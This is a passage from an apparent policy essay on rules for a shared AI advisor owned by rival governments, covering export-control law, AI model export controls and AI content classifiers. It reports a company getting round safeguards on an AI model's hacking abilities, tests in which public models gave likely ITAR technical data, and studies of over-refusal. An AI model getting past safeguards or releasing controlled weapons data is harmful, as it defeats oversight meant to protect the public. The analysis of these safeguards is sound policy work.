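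The State Department (2024) proposed a wider definition after looking for uncontrolled activities that give foreigners "a critical military or intelligence advantage". That standard depends more on the effect of the help than on its subject. The old definition was still in force in June 2026.

### How much of the answer is controlled?

Most turbine technology isn't on the Munitions List, so the reviewer turns to the EAR. The EAR control *technology*, meaning information for developing, producing or using an item, but many entries cover only technology that is "required" for a listed item. Technology counts as required only if it is "peculiarly responsible" for reaching the performance level at which controls begin.

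The regulations illustrate this with a product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or faster. Suppose methods A, B and C can produce a version that reaches 399 megahertz, and a manufacturer also needs D and E to reach 400. Only D and E count as "required", so a company may tell foreign customers about A, B and C without treating them as controlled.

The Commerce Control List covers technology required to develop or produce turbine blades from single-crystal or directionally solidified alloys that survive more than 400 hours at 1,000°C under a stress of 200 megapascals. A reviewer could in principle release the ordinary metallurgy in the advisor's answer and withhold the step that makes the blade last more than 400 hours, but the member probably asked the question to learn that step.

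| What the advisor might answer | Likely verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Single crystals last longer because they have no grain boundaries | Free | Universities teach it |
| The composition of an alloy, copied from a patent | Free | Anyone can read the patent |
| An unpublished way to cast airliner blades that last 450 hours in the test | Normally needs an EAR licence for every country except Canada | It takes the blade past 400 hours |
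| The same method, adapted for the F-35's engine | Needs ITAR approval | It is technical data for a defence article |
| Textbook advice to a foreign air force on why its engine blades crack | Probably needs ITAR approval | It is a defence service |

An answer therefore goes beyond general principles roughly when it gives unpublished detail that someone could use to make a listed blade. The third row would still be a problem for a civilian-only rule. An airline's reason for wanting that blade is entirely civilian, but the EAR require a licence anyway because the same technology would improve a fighter engine.

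### Who will use it, and for what?

An answer may need a licence even if it isn't on the control lists. *Catch-all controls* cover unlisted items that the exporter knows will help with nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or with certain missiles. For some countries, they also cover ordinary military use. "Knowledge" includes awareness that such a use is highly probable, so an exporter can't avoid the controls by not asking. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations that specified items can't be sent to without a licence, whatever their stated purpose.

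An exporter could therefore usually supply a blade alloy that lasts only 300 hours to a foreign power company without a licence, but would need one if it knew that a Chinese customer wanted the alloy for a long-range cruise missile. The catch-alls restore the purpose and user tests for whatever the lists leave out, although BIS confirms that information from fundamental research stays outside the Entity List's requirements. A separate rule still forbids Americans to knowingly support foreign work on weapons of mass destruction without a licence, even if nothing they supply falls under the EAR.

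### When a conversation is an export

Information can also count as exported without leaving the country. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States is called a *deemed export*, and the law treats it as an export to the person's country of citizenship. Caltech's *Frequently Asked Questions* notes an exception for permanent residents and certain protected people. A conversation can be a release, according to Stony Brook University's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)*. The University of Pittsburgh advises that a foreign visitor may operate equipment controlled by the EAR without a licence but may need one to receive information about its technology.

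Nationality would be a poor dividing line for a shared advisor, because each member is foreign to the others. But the members could adapt the idea by counting any answer disclosed to a naval officer as a transfer to the navy. A transport ministry that e-mailed its reactor design to the navy would then break the rule, whatever the navy did with it, though the other members would still have to find out about the e-mail.

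*United States v. Roth* is one such case. J. Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, studied plasmas, or electrically charged gases. According to *Government's Trial Brief*, by the prosecutors Dedrick, Theodore and Mackie, a company that Roth advised had Air Force contracts, starting in 2004, to develop plasma devices for steering small drones. Roth proposed to employ two graduate students, an American and a Chinese citizen named Xin Dai, and to keep Dai away from the export-controlled data.

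This separation did not last. Midpage's *United States v. Roth* (2011) recounts that Dai later had access to weekly reports, and that he and an Iranian student could use the test apparatus. Roth also took project documents to China in 2006, though apparently nobody opened the computer files there. A jury convicted Roth on every count, and a judge sentenced him to four years in prison.

Roth argued on appeal that ITAR didn't cover the data because the project's next phase involved tests on commercial aircraft (Export Law Blog). The appeals court rejected this in January 2011 because the project's final objective was to put the devices in military drones (FindLaw's *US v. Roth* (2011)). It also held that the jury had to find that Roth knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the Munitions List. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case that October (Burns (2011),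 *Supreme Court Refuses to Hear Roth Appeal*).

The court classified the data according to the project's eventual goal, which makes it harder to argue that a test based on content can avoid considering purpose. A reviewer might well have classified similar measurements differently if an airline had paid for them.

### A book and a disk

Disputes about encryption in the 1990s raised a different difficulty, because the same information can take several forms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that the Munitions List covered cryptography until 1996. In 1994 the State Department allowed an engineer, Philip Karn, to export a textbook with encryption programs printed in it, but treated a disk containing those programs as a munition. The government argued correctly that a computer could run the disk at once, while somebody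 would first have to type in the programs from the book, but anyone willing to do the typing could get around the control.

In 1992 Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish an encryption program and a paper about it. It told him he did. He sued in 1995, and a year later a federal judge held that the First Amendment protects source code as speech. At the end of 1996 the government moved commercial encryption from ITAR to the EAR but continued to restrict source code in electronic form. The judge ruled against the new regulations too.

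In May 1999 an appeals panel agreed with her by two votes to one. It objected that the rules let officials refuse a licence at their discretion, with no firm deadline and no proper review by a court. The full appeals court then withdrew that decision to rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules in January 2000 before it did. The lawsuit ended in 2003 without a final ruling on whether the old controls were constitutional.

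In rules for a shared advisor, a test based on the form of an answer would be useless, because every answer would be digital. The panel's objections also apply well beyond American law, since a member whose question was refused would want reasons, a deadline and someone to appeal to.

### Satellites that became munitions

In February 1996 a Chinese rocket carrying an American communications satellite crashed just after launch. Engineers from Loral, the company that built the satellite, helped review the accident, and their findings reached China without a licence. A congressional committee concluded that such advice could make Chinese missiles more reliable, since rockets and missiles fail for similar reasons. Loral later settled with the US government for $20 million.

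Congress responded by moving all commercial satellites and their parts onto the Munitions List from March 1999, including satellites that only relayed television. American manufacturers lost sales, and a European rival advertised satellites free of ITAR parts. The controls were probably not the only cause, because demand also fell after 2000. In 2012 the Defense and State Departments told Congress that most communications satellites could safely leave the Munitions List. Congress agreed, and by the end of 2014 most commercial satellites were back under the EAR, though exports to China remained barred.

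Help with investigating a failed launch stayed under ITAR, even for satellites that ITAR no longer covered. This control addressed the 1996 problem better than Congress's original response, which was to restrict the hardware for fifteen years, because the worry had come from the engineers' explanation of the crash.

### What a list can settle

Lists have advantages over arguments about what "peaceful" means. Metallurgists in Beijing and Boston can both check whether a blade lasts 400 hours. As with the Goods Review List for Iraq, exporters can look up an entry in advance, and officials can revise one entry without reopening the rest of the list. A single government can make these changes quickly. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the review of some chip exports to China in January, and by November BIS was tightening other controls on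 advanced chips.

The entries aren't always as clear as the one for turbine blades. Doli Pulungan was convicted of trying to export rifle scopes to Indonesia without a licence after the State Department asserted, without explaining how it had decided, that the scopes were on the Munitions List. An appeals court threw out his conviction in 2009. It accepted that judges may not review what the government puts on the list, but held that prosecutors must prove a particular scope fits the entry.

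Control lists also come to cover more civilian work as industry improves. The Commerce list covers rechargeable battery cells that store more than 350 watt-hours per kilogram, well above those in a typical electric car. Tripling a battery's energy density, as in the sample question, would exceed that threshold even if only carmakers wanted the answer. The members could raise the threshold as civilian batteries improved, but that would also allow better batteries for the drones.

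Rivals already share one such list, with mixed results. The turbine-blade entry comes from the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control forum of 42 countries that includes Russia and the United States. Its members agree on the list by consensus, but each government decides for itself which exports to license and who may receive them. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, consensus on new entries became so difficult that the United States and some allies began adding controls on their own, including on quantum computers. The owners of a shared advisor would need to agree on new entries far more often.

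### From model weights to access

The American government has had trouble deciding which part of an AI system to put on its export control list. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added the weights of the most advanced closed models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 operations whose developers had not published the weights. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025) gives 15 May as the general deadline for compliance, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

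Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the entry stayed in the regulations until a new rule removed it on 19 November 2026. For the eighteen months before that, an exporter who checked the list would have found a control that the government had promised not to enforce.

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring it to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos or Fable models to any foreign person anywhere. The letter, quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, expressly included deemed exports, so it applied to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Another company, reportedly Amazon, had found a way around the safeguards that stopped Fable from giving users the hacking abilities of Mythos. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched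 both models off for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. The department let selected partners use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*).

The government stretched a catch-all provision very far to justify the letter. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter relied partly on a rule about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied its licensing requirement worldwide. The letter didn't identify any item for which the models were "required". It also treated remote access to a model as an export, although BIS had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not an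 export. The government had a plausible reason to worry, since a model that finds software flaws can help an attacker as well as a hospital. But Hoefer's *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (2026) notes that the government had not published the letter, so outsiders knew its scope and reasoning mostly at second hand.

The more specific November rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China and certain other countries. This combines a user test with a quantity test. An exemption for computing used only for systems that recommend products or content adds a purpose test.

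Along with this rule, BIS claimed that an existing ban on supplying chips "for an entity" in China had covered some rented computing since 2023. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) predicts that this will astonish many companies that had believed such rentals were legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity would not fall under the EAR, because the provider ships nothing to the user. Exporters therefore could not tell from the text of the old rule how BIS would interpret it.

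### Can an answer be technical data?

None of these measures classifies what a model tells its users, but the older rules may already do so. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that they do, because the definitions of technical data and technology depend on what the information is for, regardless of who or what produced it. This reading is sound. If an engineer needs a licence to send a blade design abroad, it would be odd if a company could avoid the requirement by having a model write the design.

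The article reports tests that the Law Reform Institute ran with someone who used to classify items for the State Department. They asked public models from four American developers plain questions, without any tricks. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of weapon. Nobody built anything from the answers, so the tests don't show whether the designs would work.

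A Just Security article argues that a company may not always have a defence in saying that its model only repeats published material, because a model can combine scattered public facts into guidance that nobody has published, and an answer to one user isn't a publication. The article concludes that the company running a closed model is probably the exporter, even if a user tricked the model into answering. When it was written, neither the State Department nor BIS had issued authoritative guidance on any of this.

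Classifying a single answer can take an expert hours. The result also depends on the recipient's nationality and location, which the operator of an ordinary chatbot can't reliably determine. The operator of a shared advisor would at least know which government was asking, and could hold an answer back while reviewers read it.

The reviewers could still get stuck on the turbine alloy. If the advisor invents a new one, nobody will have measured how long a blade made from it lasts. Somebody would have to cast a blade and keep it under load at 1,000°C for nearly seventeen days to learn whether it passes 400 hours. Metallurgists can extrapolate from shorter tests, but they need a sample first, and they can't make one without the advisor's answer. Until a sample is tested, the reviewers would have to rely on a prediction, most likely the advisor's own.

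## AI systems that sort questions by content

An expert can take hours to decide whether a single answer counts as technical data. AI companies have to decide within seconds, so they have automated the job. They run *classifiers*, separate AI systems that label conversations as acceptable or worrying, much as a spam filter labels e-mail. They also train the model itself to hold back dangerous details. A shared advisor could use either method to judge a question as it arrives, which no export-control office could do. But the companies built these systems to detect help with weapons and cyberattacks, and a civilian-only rule would forbid much more than that.

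### A filter for nuclear weapons questions

Anthropic built a nuclear classifier with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of the American nuclear stockpile. It is meant to distinguish conversations about developing nuclear weapons from those about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA staff first spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of warning signs that was not too secret to share with Anthropic, which turned it into the classifier.

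Testing the classifier was difficult because the NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore used examples from the NNSA to generate artificial prompts, some worrying and some harmless. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels, Anthropic refined the system, and they repeated the process. In the reported test, the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the weapons questions, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all the prompts correctly.

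Real conversations were harder to classify. Anthropic ran the classifier on a share of Claude's traffic, and when events in the Middle East got people talking about nuclear weapons, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who were sending Claude worrying prompts and didn't know it was running.

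Heidy Khlaaf, who has a background in nuclear safety and is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, calls the project security theatre. She argues that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never saw any nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. This objection would be weaker against a shared advisor, because a system that outperforms every human expert might work out what its training data left out.

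The members would have more trouble with the list of warning signs. Exporters can read the Commerce Control List, but the NNSA wrote its indicators for a company it trusted. If one nuclear-armed member wrote the advisor's list, the others would have to take its word that the list was complete and didn't block ordinary reactor research.

Members could still borrow the testing method. Each could write sample questions, mark them as allowed or forbidden, and compare its marks with everyone else's. This would measure how often rivals agree before any of them has a real question at stake.

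### How much a clean test proves

The published percentages reveal roughly how many of the test prompts were harmless. There were no false alarms, so every mistake was a weapons question that the classifier missed. It missed 5.2 per cent of the weapons questions, and these misses made up 3.8 per cent of all the prompts:

share of weapons questions = 3.8 ÷ 5.2 ≈ 73 per cent

The other 27 per cent were harmless, which is about 81 prompts out of 300. Getting all 81 right is a good result, but the sample is small. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of harmless questions would still have a one-in-twenty chance of passing 81 of them without a mistake (0.964^81 ≈ 0.05). By the usual 95 per cent standard, the test is therefore compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 per cent. This calculation also assumes that real questions resemble the artificial ones, and the conversations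 about the Middle East suggest that some do not.

A small false-alarm rate matters a great deal when forbidden questions are rare. Suppose that one question in 10,000 is forbidden, that the classifier catches 94.8 per cent of those, and that it wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. A million questions would then produce these flags:

| | Questions | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Forbidden | 100 | 95 |
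| Harmless | 999,900 | 9,999 |

Only 95 of the 10,094 flags are correct, fewer than 1 in 100. For half the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500. To show a rate that low at the same 95 per cent standard, the members would need a test of more than 30,000 harmless questions with no false alarms.

The flags would still be useful if somebody read them. An advisor that received 10,000 questions a day would flag about 100 harmless questions and, on average, one forbidden question. A well-staffed office could probably read them all. But reviewers who had approved ninety-nine in a row might not check the next one carefully, like plant operators who stop trusting an alarm that keeps going off. Automatically refusing every flagged question would remove the need for reviewers, but about 100 harmless questions would go unanswered every day.

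A civilian-only rule would cover far more than nuclear weapons, so more questions would break it. If one question in 100 were forbidden, about half the flags would be correct at the same error rates. But the error rates would probably get worse, because many harmless questions about ships, satellites and engines look just like the ones a navy would ask, whereas few look like a request for a bomb design.

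### Judging the answer instead of the asker

OpenAI used to train its models to decide whether to answer a question mainly by its apparent intent. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how this failed on a question about igniting fireworks from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model answered one version in full and refused another that sounded more suspicious, although the danger came from the figures, which both versions asked for.

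The company introduced a replacement, called *safe-completion*, with GPT-5 in August 2025. The model learns to choose among answering fully, giving only general guidance, and refusing while suggesting something safer. During training, one automatic grader scores each answer for helpfulness and another scores it for safety, both from 0 to 1, and the model's reward is the product of the two scores.

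Suppose a detailed recipe scores 0.9 for helpfulness but 0 for safety, so its reward is 0. A bare refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, for a reward of 0.1. A general explanation that scores 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety gets a reward of 0.6, so the model learns to give the general explanation.

OpenAI's test for questions about wrongdoing is "meaningful facilitation". An answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act. The model may describe in broad terms how car thieves work, for example, but not give targeted instructions. Applying this threshold requires predicting some of an answer's effects, so it is partly a consequence test. Stated intent should only make the model more restrictive. If someone says they want to blow up a building, the model should refuse even general information that it would give to anyone else. Someone who claims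 a good purpose isn't supposed to get extra detail, so there is less to gain from lying than under an ordinary purpose test.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method on two pairs of models. The models in the first pair had the same design and differed only in safety training. The second pair was o3 and GPT-5 Thinking, which also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, and an AI grader checked the answers against OpenAI's policies.

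In the first pair, safe-completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer. Overall safety stayed about the same on clearly harmless and clearly malicious prompts, though safe-completion did slightly worse on malicious requests about crime and weapons. GPT-5 Thinking was safer than o3 by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

The researchers also tested the models on 620 prompts about dangerous biology. In the controlled pair, the new training did not improve safety, but safe answers became about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers, 14.7 per cent could have led to moderate or severe harm, compared with 42.7 per cent of o3's.

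Finally, people compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour without seeing OpenAI's policies or knowing which model had written which answer:

| Model | Answers judged safe | Judged more helpful than its pair |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled pair, trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| Controlled pair, safe-completion | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

This is reasonable evidence that developers do better to judge the answer than to guess at the asker's motives. But OpenAI was evaluating its own method. The human reviewers had a good record on office-type tasks, but they weren't weapons experts, and a layperson can easily miss the one detail that matters in a virology answer. GPT-5 may also have outperformed o3 partly because it is a more capable model.

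The method disadvantages honest users. When GPT-5 got the fireworks question, it recommended official safety standards and the manufacturer's data sheet and withheld the figures. A professional can look up the figures elsewhere. A member that asked the shared advisor about turbine alloys would have no other source, and a safe-completion might include only the fact that single crystals last longer, which the member's engineers already know. A member loses more when the withheld detail is further beyond what anyone else could supply.

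### Who may ask about the hospital's software

General guidance is no use for the question "What flaws are there in this hospital software?" The hospital has to know the exact flaws to repair them.

Anthropic's guidance published with Fable 5 divides cybersecurity requests into four categories: prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign. It prohibits requests such as those for ransomware because they help attackers far more than defenders. Benign requests include help with installing updates. Professional testers break into systems as part of their job, so a legitimate high-risk request differs from a harmful one in "who is doing the work, and under what authorization", neither of which the text of the request establishes.

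Anthropic also gives the classifier a *safety margin*, so it blocks many low-risk requests and some benign ones to be surer of catching dangerous ones. A wider margin lets fewer attackers through but also blocks more requests from hospitals. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

AI companies have added checks on who the user is to recover some of the help lost to content filters. In February 2026, OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, which checks people's identities before loosening the filters for them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) reports that by April OpenAI was extending the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Anthropic was more cautious and gave only about 40 organisations access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber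 tools to verified users* (2026).

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) shows how vetting users changes the answers they get. In one example, a user asks for a working demonstration of an attack on a published software flaw, to check that a repair has worked. GPT-5.5 normally declines and offers a tool that detects vulnerable versions, but it writes the demonstration for a verified defender. If the defender then asks to try the attack on a live system, GPT-5.5 declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which only a smaller group can use, goes ahead. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and didn't intend it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5, so members of that group get more answers because of who they are.

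Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026. Individuals can join the lowest, Defense Access, with a photo ID and a description of their work. Red Team Access is for organisations that test security by attacking systems. They must show evidence such as professional certificates, and in-house teams must confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Specialized Access covers the riskiest tests on critical systems such as power grids, and Anthropic reviews each application with the US government. Anthropic aims to decide on applications for Defense Access within two days and for Red Team Access within two weeks, but sets no target for Specialized Access.

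Anthropic's categories and tiers together would probably treat requests about the hospital's software like this:

| Request | Category | Who gets an answer |
|---|---|---|
| How do we install the latest update? | Benign | Anyone |
| Which flaws can ordinary tools already find? | Low-risk dual use | Anyone, but the filter blocks many such requests |
| Can you write a working attack so that we can test our repair? | High-risk dual use | Verified testers |
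| Can you lock the patient records until the hospital pays? | Prohibited | Nobody |

The sample question could fall into either dual-use category, depending on how hard the flaws are to find. Anthropic tries to stop Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. By that standard, almost every new flaw a shared advisor found would be high-risk, since the advisor is by definition far better than anything else. The content test would then send nearly every serious security question to the user test.

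The user test works best when a hospital asks about software that only it uses. But most hospitals buy their software, and a rival's hospitals may run the same product. A health ministry could prove its identity, show that it owns its computers and have an honest reason for asking, yet still receive a list of ways to break into another member's hospital systems.

The members could require the advisor to report any software flaw to the software's maker and every member at the same time, so that they could all start repairs together. But governments don't always want flaws disclosed. The US government's stated position, which Anthropic quotes approvingly, is that disclosing a new flaw serves the national interest "in the vast majority of cases", so in some cases it might prefer to keep a flaw secret.

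Anthropic's terms for security firms suggest a more modest arrangement. A firm's staff may use Claude on a customer's behalf if the customer receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed, never the model's raw output. The advisor's operators could likewise give the hospital a repaired program instead of a list of flaws. This would slow down anyone who wanted to use the answer to attack a rival, but it might not stop them, because attackers can sometimes build an attack from a published repair, as Anthropic notes.

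Someone also has to decide whom to trust. In *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*, Gold (2026) reports that Sasha Baker, OpenAI's head of national security policy, said the company shouldn't be the only one to decide who gets access. Both companies, being American, consult the American government. Each owner of a shared advisor would have to let its rivals help vet its security teams, or vet them itself and ask the rivals to believe the results.

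### "Helps build a weapon" and "military"

Military users can pass these checks. In April 2026, OpenAI was opening its programme to vetted bodies at every level of American government, and the Pentagon took part in a workshop on OpenAI's latest model. In November, OpenAI's *Strengthening NATO and allied cyber defenses with AI* described how NATO uses its models to protect allied networks, processing up to 300 billion tokens (short pieces of text) a month. The head of NATO's communications agency said such tools "enhance our operational advantage", according to The Straits Times' *Defence alliance NATO partners with OpenAI on cybersecurity*. The same programme includes the EU's cybersecurity agency, and Ukraine uses OpenAI's tools to protect civilian infrastructure.

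The access tiers therefore separate trusted users from untrusted ones, and an army can be a trusted user. This fits the companies' terms, which now forbid particular military uses rather than all of them. It also makes technical sense, because finding a flaw in a hospital's network is much the same work as finding one in a military headquarters' network.

Tests of ordinary models suggest that a military subject alone doesn't make them refuse. *ARMOR 2025* (2026) tested a range of models on matters such as military law and rules of engagement, and the models that refused most often did so on only 1 to 2 per cent of the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) found that general-purpose models refused between 26 and 98 per cent of 221 realistic soldiers' questions. However, the researchers work for a company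 that sells military AI, and the veterans who wrote the questions chose ones that a model might treat as unsafe. The two sets of questions aren't directly comparable, and the most likely reason for the gap is that the second contained far more about violence and weapons.

Questions about weapons and military questions overlap only partly. A terrorist who asks how to build a nuclear bomb belongs to no army, but the NNSA's classifier should catch the question. A general who asks how to move 50,000 soldiers and their food across a country in a week needs timetables, fuel estimates and bridge strengths. None of this helps anyone build a weapon, and a relief agency might ask for the same information after an earthquake. A weapons filter would let the general's question through, but a civilian-only rule would have to stop it.

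To build a classifier for "military", the members would need a list of warning signs like the NNSA's. The NNSA could write one because making a nuclear bomb involves some steps that people rarely take for any other purpose. Armies do many things that civilians also do, such as buying trucks, forecasting the weather and treating the sick. The members could list a few signs fairly specific to armed forces, such as aiming a missile or hiding a submarine, and a classifier might learn to recognise those well. That classifier would enforce a ban on help with fighting, which is narrower than a civilian-only rule but easier to define.

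Current filters would probably have little effect on most of the eight sample questions. A cybersecurity classifier might stop the hospital-software question, and a biological one might hold back parts of the vaccine answer. The nuclear classifier should treat a ship reactor as nuclear energy unless the conversation turned to bomb material. The questions about wheat, ships in distress, alloys and batteries do not resemble requests for weapons, although each answer would be useful to an army. The border negotiation question is even harder to classify by content, because a peace mediator and a government planning to take territory could use the same words to ask what the neighbour is likely to concede, and need the same answer.

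## How economic, scientific and diplomatic gains become military power

Even if the members built a classifier that recognised and refused every military question, a government could still ask how to grow more wheat, run cheaper factories and get better terms from its neighbours, then spend the gains on its armed forces. The rule would be clearly defined, but it would still let governments gain the military advantage it was meant to withhold.

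How much this matters depends on *fungibility*, or how readily a state can turn one kind of advantage, such as wealth, into another, such as military power. Political scientists call the resources a state could convert into military strength its *latent power*.

### Taxes, farm workers and furnaces

Growth raises military power most simply through taxes. Suppose two countries have economies of $1 trillion and each spends 3 per cent of its income on defence. One grows at 2 per cent a year. The other uses the advisor so well that it grows at 8 per cent, which is slower than China averaged in the three decades after 1980. After 20 years the first economy has grown by a factor of 1.02^20 ≈ 1.49 and the second by 1.08^20 ≈ 4.66, so the second country's economy and defence budget are both about 3.1 times as large as the first's.

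| Years | Faster economy ÷ slower economy | Share of income the slower country must spend to match its rival's 3 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 | 4.0% |
| 10 | 1.8 | 5.3% |
| 15 | 2.4 | 7.1% |
| 20 | 3.1 | 9.4% |

The faster-growing country can outspend its rival threefold without raising the share of income it spends on defence, so it never has to announce a rearmament programme. Its lead in weapons grows more slowly than its lead in income, because armed forces use equipment they bought years ago. Over the 20 years, it spends about $1.5 trillion on defence, twice its rival's total of about $740 billion.

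Advice on civilian questions can also free people and materials for military use. If farmers raise yields by a quarter with no extra work, they can grow the same harvest with four fifths of the land and labour. A country with five million farm workers could spare a million of them for factories or the army. A better car battery would leave more oil for tanks and aircraft.

Civilian technology can also help the armed forces directly. Even if the members somehow kept a new turbine alloy from the air force, the company that used it in airliner engines would have built the furnaces and trained the staff needed to make fighter engines.

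### Trade as a weapon

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two other ways trade makes a state stronger. The *supply effect* is that imports give it more of the goods it needs for war. The *influence effect* is that its partners come to depend on the trade, so it can threaten to stop. In 1938 Germany took more than half of Bulgaria's exports, while Bulgaria accounted for less than 2 per cent of Germany's trade, so a break would have been disastrous for Bulgaria but only a nuisance for Germany. The book attracted little notice when it came out, but *Barry Eichengreen explains why a book published in 1945* describes how its ideas have returned to prominence.

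Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, tested the influence effect on data from 2001 to 2021. They measured one country's power over another by comparing how far each relied on the other's exports, giving more weight to goods that are hard to replace. They also counted 19 million events between governments, from offers of talks to military threats. When the imbalance between two countries rose by one standard deviation, dealings between them rose by 38.4 per cent the next year, or 18.8 per cent measured against the median pair.

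To check that the talks were not causing the trade imbalance, Liu and Yang repeated the test using changes in trade predicted from what each country bought before 2000 and how exporters later performed in the rest of the world. The result held, but it shows only that unequal trade leads governments to hold talks more often. Liu and Yang say they cannot assess what the talks achieved, because nobody knows what would have happened without them. NBER circulated the paper before any peer review.

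A member could use the shared advisor to gain this kind of leverage without mentioning a weapon. It might ask which industrial chemicals its neighbours would find hardest to buy elsewhere, and how to make them more cheaply than anyone else. Liu and Yang found that dependence on chemicals, machinery, and optical and medical instruments had an especially strong effect on negotiations. But to a reviewer, the question would look like an ordinary request for export advice.

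### Could one member outgrow the rest?

In the example with 2 and 8 per cent growth, the gap widens steadily. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) considers whether the gap could widen until one country produced nearly everything. The essay is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning AI that can automate physical as well as mental work. An economy with AGI could use its output to build more machine workers, which would produce more output. Its growth rate would then rise as the economy grew.

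The essay models this with the equation Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t), where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k is a constant. The growth rate is k times current output, so the bigger economy always grows faster. Suppose one bloc starts with 60 per cent of world output and initially grows at 1 per cent a year, while everyone else initially grows at 0.67 per cent. The bloc has 67 per cent of world output after 50 years, 86 per cent after 90 years and 98 per cent after 99 years. In year 100 the equation gives it infinite output, so this is an illustration rather than a forecast. Forethought acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth by much.

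The essay considers four objections:

- **Trade:** Countries that trade grow as a group, so a country with a quarter of world output could not outgrow the other three quarters. It would need more than half. Forethought considers it plausible that leading in AI would take the United States past that mark, and puts the United States and its allies above it already.
- **Self-sufficiency:** No country makes everything it needs, and computer chips in particular depend on suppliers in many places. Cutting off trade would therefore hurt, but a leader might accept a short loss or separate gradually.
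- **Copying:** Countries that are behind can adopt inventions that the leader had to discover. Forethought finds this the most convincing objection, because the leader would have to stop its own companies from selling abroad as well as keep out spies.
- **Precedent:** Members of a winning bloc might fear that some of them would later do the same to the others. A shared ideology could reassure them, and a single country would not have the problem.

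*Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* tentatively concludes that the leading country probably could, but only with a large, coordinated effort to prevent copying. One reader who commented on the LessWrong version thinks copying would be less of an obstacle, because spies would have nobody to recruit once AI systems had replaced the people who knew the secrets. On this view, even a small nation with a long enough head start could outgrow the rest of the world, unless others attacked it or imposed a very strong embargo.

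A shared advisor would make such a head start harder to get. If one member suddenly grew at 8 per cent, its rivals could ask the same advisor how it was growing so fast and how to catch up. People would also still have to build the factories, at least until the advisor helped someone build robots to do it. But equal access doesn't guarantee equal growth, since a member with more engineers or cheaper energy would get more out of the same answer.

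### When a rival gains more

International relations scholars argued about this problem in the late 1980s and early 1990s. Joseph Grieco held that states care about *relative gains*, or how much they gain compared with others, because today's partner may be tomorrow's enemy. He wrote a state's satisfaction with a deal as U = V − k(W − V), where V is its own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap.

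Suppose the advisor's answers are worth 10 to one member and 4 to another. If k is 1, the second member's satisfaction is 4 − (10 − 4) = −2, so it would rather have no advisor. If k is 0.5, its satisfaction is 4 − 0.5 × (10 − 4) = 1, so it stays.

Duncan Snidal replied that the worry weakens when there are more than two states. Suppose there is a third country that gains nothing. If the second member compares itself with the average of the other two, which is 5, its satisfaction even at k = 1 is 4 − (5 − 4) = 3. By leaving, it would keep up with one country but fall behind others. The worry weakens less when two members are far stronger than the rest and mainly watch each other, which fairly describes the countries most likely to build a shared advisor.

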